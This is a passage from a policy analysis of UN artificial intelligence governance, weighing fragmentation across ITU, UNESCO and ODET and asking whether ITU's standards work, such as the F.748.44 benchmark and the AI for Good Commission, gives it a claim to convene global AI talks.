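In the same session, though, Teleanu said there was not much duplication in the Compact's new proposals. Overlap is easier to find in the services that ITU and UNESCO already offer governments.

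Counting projects, the usual way to measure the UN's AI activity, cannot show whether the work is too fragmented. ITU compiles a yearly list of UN AI projects, which grew from 406 in 2024 to 729 in 2025. ITU, UNDP and UNESCO have turned the list into the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable website that held more than 800 projects by March 2026.

Some of the 80% increase in a year may come from better reporting. The number of projects also doesn't measure duplication, since even a large total would involve none if every project addressed a different problem. The Hub sorts projects by a common set of categories, so someone could use it to look for projects with the same task in the same country. In December 2025, the Assembly asked the IAWG-AI to map training programmes and find gaps, but not to look for the overlaps that critics complain about.

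In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of international regimes in other fields to examine whether a central body would do better. They found that a central institution has more political weight and spares governments from having to follow many bodies. It can also be slow and brittle, and it must choose between strict rules and wide membership, because states stay out of bodies that ask too much of them. They concluded that design matters most and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

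They were less sure about forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer it wants. This can weaken rules, since a state that loses in one body tries again in another. It can also allow work to continue when one body is stuck. Experience at the UN gives some support to both views. Developing countries used the WSIS review to seek commitments on AI, while the EU tried to keep the subject with the Compact. Governments that the United States blocks at ITU can still turn to UNESCO. A single UN agency for AI would remove that option, and a determined opponent would need to block only one body.

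In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a small AI office in the Secretariat, drawing on existing UN bodies, rather than such an agency. It deferred the question of a stronger institution until the risks became more serious. ODET now does much of the work the advisory body wanted that office to do, though it covers digital technology as a whole.

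The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), which the IAWG-AI wrote, sets out the agencies' case for their own role. It argues that AI governance needs different functions, from research to standards to monitoring, and that UN bodies already perform them. It therefore recommends continuing a "networked approach". It cautions against copying the bodies that oversee aviation or nuclear energy, because those deal with specific subjects and AI is decentralized.

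The argument about expertise is strong. The World Health Organization knows more about medical AI than a general AI agency would, and health ministries already work with it. But in the white paper, agencies reviewed whether agencies should keep their roles, and the two with the most at stake led the review. Its recommendation to present the UN's tools as one "combined toolbox" amounts to an admission that governments have trouble navigating them.

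*AI Governance Beyond 2025* (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025), a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, reported "coordination fatigue" from overlapping mandates but still advised the UN to coordinate its AI work rather than centralize it. The study drew on only three interviews, so it is limited evidence, but it shows that one can agree with the critics about the problem and still reject a merger.

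A merger of ITU, UNESCO and ODET does not appear to be close. Guterres began a cost-cutting reform called UN80 in March 2025. His proposals that September did not include combining the three, though they did include studying a merger of UNDP with the UN's project-services office. He could not have combined ITU and UNESCO on his own, since the members of both agencies would have to agree.

On balance, the UN's AI work is too fragmented in its meetings and its advice to governments, where the overlap takes up staff time in small countries. The case is weaker for rules and expertise, because the agencies know different things. ITU and UNESCO could fix the overlap in advice without a new institution by agreeing on a single readiness assessment.

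Governments will revisit the structure when they review the Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. They may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

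## Does writing standards give ITU a claim to convene AI governance?

Unlike UNESCO and ODET, ITU writes technical standards and has companies as members alongside governments. This gives it a good claim to convene talks on technical questions, such as how to test a model or identify an AI agent (a program that acts on someone's behalf), but a weaker claim to convene talks on what AI should be allowed to do.

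### The argument from Geneva

At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardization bureau, argued that standards are the most practical starting point for cooperation in "a domain where consensus has proven elusive" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, then ITU's deputy Secretary-General, said at the same summit that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate, which leaves "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live.

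Most countries have little influence over either. At ITU, a small country can at least comment on a draft alongside the companies that build the technology, since ITU's members include over 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations (*AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push*, 2026). Governments that disagree about restricting a model might still agree on how to measure its errors, and they would need such measurements for any later treaty.

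The officials are probably right about treaties. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the same summit that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Governments have kept trying. The UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. A Finnish minister said it had heeded a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, but such a call falls far short of a treaty.

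Standards are easier to agree on, partly because they usually leave out what governments disagree about. Two governments can accept the same test of a model's reasoning without agreeing on who may sell the model or what it may do.

### How a proposal becomes a standard

An ITU Recommendation starts with a contribution, a written proposal from a member to a study group. If the group takes it up, editors draft a text and revise it as members comment. Once the group consents to the text, the wider membership has a few weeks to comment, and ITU approves the text if nobody raises a substantial objection. This quick route is for technical texts. Drafts with policy or regulatory implications go through a slower procedure that includes a formal consultation of governments.

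F.748.44, a Recommendation on benchmarking AI models, went through the quick approval route. China Telecom and China's industry ministry proposed it in April 2024, according to ITU's *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024), and a first draft was ready by the end of that month. Study Group 21, which had taken over the work, consented to the text on 24 January 2025. ITU approved it on 16 March, less than a year after the proposal.

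ITU (2025) describes its standards process as inclusive and transparent, with every participant heard. That may be true for members, but outsiders cannot check who asked for which changes to F.748.44, because ITU restricts the original proposal and the drafts to account holders.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

ITU Recommendations are voluntary, but companies often have reason to follow them. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), told Stokel-Walker that international standards give a company credibility and access to markets and make it "more bankable".

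Governments can make a standard compulsory in practice, most simply through procurement. A health ministry buying a chatbot could require bidders to report their results under F.748.44, and any company that wanted the contract would have to run the tests.

A legislature can also give standards legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows designated European standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. European standards bodies write those standards, so ITU's work would have this effect only if those bodies adopted it.

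Trade rules add some pressure to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their product regulations on relevant ones, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that wrote its own test for robots might have to defend it against a complaint from an exporter. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more readily to a robot than to a chatbot sold online.

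Other voluntary commitments also give standards more weight. In November 2026, ITU and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched a pledge on AI's environmental footprint. Signatories commit to act in line with internationally recognized standards, according to ITU (2026). A company that signs the pledge but ignores the standards risks embarrassment, but probably no more serious consequence.

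### F.748.44 and the testing system

F.748.44 covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Its requirements cover understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, as the contents list in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) shows. Tests should include multiple-choice and subjective questions of varying difficulty, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*. The standard provides for both automated and manual scoring.

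None of the standard's chapter headings mentions safety, bias or rights. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024), an early summary of the project, said evaluation mattered "at the society level" for understanding the potential risks of models. ITU's summary of the approved text leaves this out and stresses fair comparison and help for users choosing products. The omission may not reflect a change of purpose, but the finished standard looks better suited to comparing products than to finding dangerous ones.

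Later work goes somewhat further. In December 2025, ITU approved F.748.77, a general framework for assessing foundation models. Its criteria include security, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. Another study group has begun work on separate guidelines for benchmarking the security of such models.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, leads the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working testing system. The system's backers call it global public infrastructure for AI evaluation, and at the July summit they launched an international initiative to develop it with others. The launch probably took place at a workshop on 8 July, which the organizers described as an "open, exploratory discussion", according to the agenda in Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026). The international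 part of the project is therefore likely at an early stage.

The standard describes what kinds of question to ask, but whoever runs the tests has to choose the questions, the languages and the weight of each score. Controlling the testing system could therefore matter more than writing the standard.

### What the 470 standards cover

ITU often cites the size of its catalogue. Its *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025) reports over 470 AI standards, published or in development. Four months later, ITU gave its Council the same figure for "AI standards and related publications". Neither document states how many are finished standards.

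More than 150 of the items are Recommendations from Study Group 21, which works on multimedia. Much of the rest concerns networks, including methods for predicting speech quality. Some of the work is closer to public concerns about AI. For example, Study Group 17 is writing standards on security threats from AI agents and on managing the agents' identities. Study Group 5 has a new standard for assessing AI's environmental impact.

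ITU does not break down the total by subject, so any estimate of how much of it concerns safety, rights or accountability is rough. A small sample of 18 titles from Study Group 21's web pages and the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue, includes one about data protection and three that touch on safety or accountability: F.748.44, F.748.77 and a standard for systems that detect how drivers behave. The other 14 deal with subjects such as chips, model compression, data annotation and network automation.

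That is 4 out of 18, on a generous reading. The share is too low in one respect, because the sample contains none of Study Group 17's security work, and too high in another, because it has few standards from the network groups. A reasonable guess is that about 50 to 90 of the 470 items, or between a tenth and a fifth, bear on safety, rights or accountability. Most of these probably concern security and reliability, with very few on rights.

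### Partners that are also competitors

ISO, IEC and IEEE have published standards that are closer to what people usually mean by AI governance than most of ITU's catalogue. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organization should manage AI risks and responsibilities. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published a standard in 2021 for addressing ethical concerns while designing a system.

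ITU's advantage is that governments are members and sit with industry in its study groups. ISO and IEC work through national standards organizations and committees, and IEEE through individual experts and companies. ITU also publishes its finished Recommendations for free, while ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, a difference that matters to a small company or a poor country.

The organizations cooperate as well as compete. ITU, ISO and IEC have a partnership called the World Standards Cooperation, and since July 2025 they have shared a database with IEEE that lists over 800 AI standards and technical publications. A regulator can use it to see what already exists before asking for something new, but two bodies can still write similar standards.

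ITU also coordinates with other standards bodies on some drafts. For F.748.77, it named an IEEE committee and the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC as contacts. A wider group of standards bodies has produced two papers on detecting deepfakes. ITU, ISO and IEC hold AI standards summits, the first in New Delhi in 2024 and the second in Seoul in December 2025. Participants in Seoul adopted a joint statement on developing AI standards.

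So ITU can bring the standards bodies together, but it relies on the others for much of the content closest to governance.

### AI for Good and its Commission

ITU uses AI for Good to reach people who would never attend a study group. The initiative has over 50 UN partners, and its summit had a governance programme before the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue. In July 2025, ministers attended an "AI Governance Dialogue" at the summit, with co-chairs from the United Arab Emirates and France.

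ITU reported over 12,000 participants from 177 countries in July 2026, but that total covers both the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum. Richardson (2026), in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, reported about 4,000 at the summit itself and described it as mainly a chance for companies, academics and countries to show off applications, robots and cars, with policy discussions alongside.

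ITU also uses the summit to start standards work. Constantin (2026) reported in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that ITU announced a focus group there to prepare for formal standards on keeping AI agents identifiable and under human control. The group's backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea. ITU's claim to convene is strongest here, because the problem is technical and few other bodies could bring these backers together.

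The AI for Good Global Commission is more ambitious. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, chair it, and it met for the first time on 8 July 2026. ITU provides the secretariat. The membership list in IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* has 44 names:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 27 |
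| Governments, including three presidents | 8 |
| International organizations | 6 |
| Foundations and nonprofits | 2 |
| Industry associations | 1 |

The corporate members include the heads of Nvidia, Amazon and ZTE, and senior figures from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. No official of the American or Chinese government is on the list.

The Commission cannot make rules. Members meet once a year and issue calls to action on trust, access and the use of AI for global problems. According to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), it is most likely to succeed in bringing AI to people who lack internet access, and unlikely to agree on concrete goals when governments are so far apart on regulation. ITU also has the most experience with access, including through the Broadband Commission, the model for this one.

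The work on trust is more contentious. The AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* says this work includes examining "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI. A group with a corporate majority will therefore advise on how far governments should intervene in the work of companies, including some of its own members.

### Who decides what counts as good

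In July, over 45 civil society organizations, academics and other experts objected to the Commission's membership. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they praised ITU's record of including different groups in digital policy and said the Commission was hard to reconcile with that record. They asked for independent civil society and academic members, a regular channel for outside expertise, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the UN's other AI bodies. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued that local organizations are the quickest to hear from people AI has harmed.

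ITU does not appear to have answered the letter directly. The AI for Good Global Commission says on its website that new members will broaden its perspectives and that its work will complement the Panel and the Dialogue. It also describes itself as including civil society, though only two of its listed members come from foundations and nonprofits, one of whom chairs a group of business leaders, and none comes from a university. ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) points out that civil society helps shape the WSIS Forum's agenda. This is a fair defence of ITU in general, but it does not explain the Commission's membership.

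Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now complained more broadly that the summit "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means". Access Now held a counter-event a week later, partly over the UN's partnerships with technology companies that the group links to human rights abuses. ITU's best reply is that it cannot influence companies that stay away. This justifies inviting them, but is a weaker reason to give them most of the seats.

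China's role raises a different problem. Chinese organizations proposed F.748.44 and took the lead on the testing system. The draft of F.748.77 also came from Chinese organizations: CAICT, China Mobile, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhejiang Lab submitted it for consent. Chinese experts also lead ITU's new focus group on embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Because robots are goods, standards for them could carry more weight under trade rules than a chatbot benchmark.

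Chinese organizations proposed work and other members let it through, which doesn't show that China has captured ITU. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs Study Group 17, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while the Chinese "have organized themselves". China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, called for openness and inclusiveness at the summit. But ITU's claim to convene depends on both sides accepting the results, and American developers may have little interest in a benchmark that Chinese institutions wrote and run, even if it is good.

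Even a benchmark with authors from every region would involve value judgments. Future Ethics, which tests AI systems, cited an example from the UN scientific panel's preliminary report in which AI translation into Tigrinya, a language of 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had confused smallpox with syphilis and antibiotics with insecticide. A model could make such mistakes and still score well on a test without Tigrinya questions. Deciding which languages to include, or how much a dangerous error should count against a fluent answer, is partly political, and engineers in a study group have no special authority to do it.

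ITU can reply that its members approve every standard and that anyone is free to ignore one. That reply is more convincing for a signalling protocol, which mostly affects the companies that helped write it, than for a benchmark that a ministry might use to choose a medical chatbot, because patients had no part in writing the benchmark. Resolution 214 adds little support, since governments tied ITU's AI work mainly to networks. ITU could answer part of the objection under its existing procedures by publishing drafts of such benchmarks and using the slower approval process, which includes formal consultation of governments.
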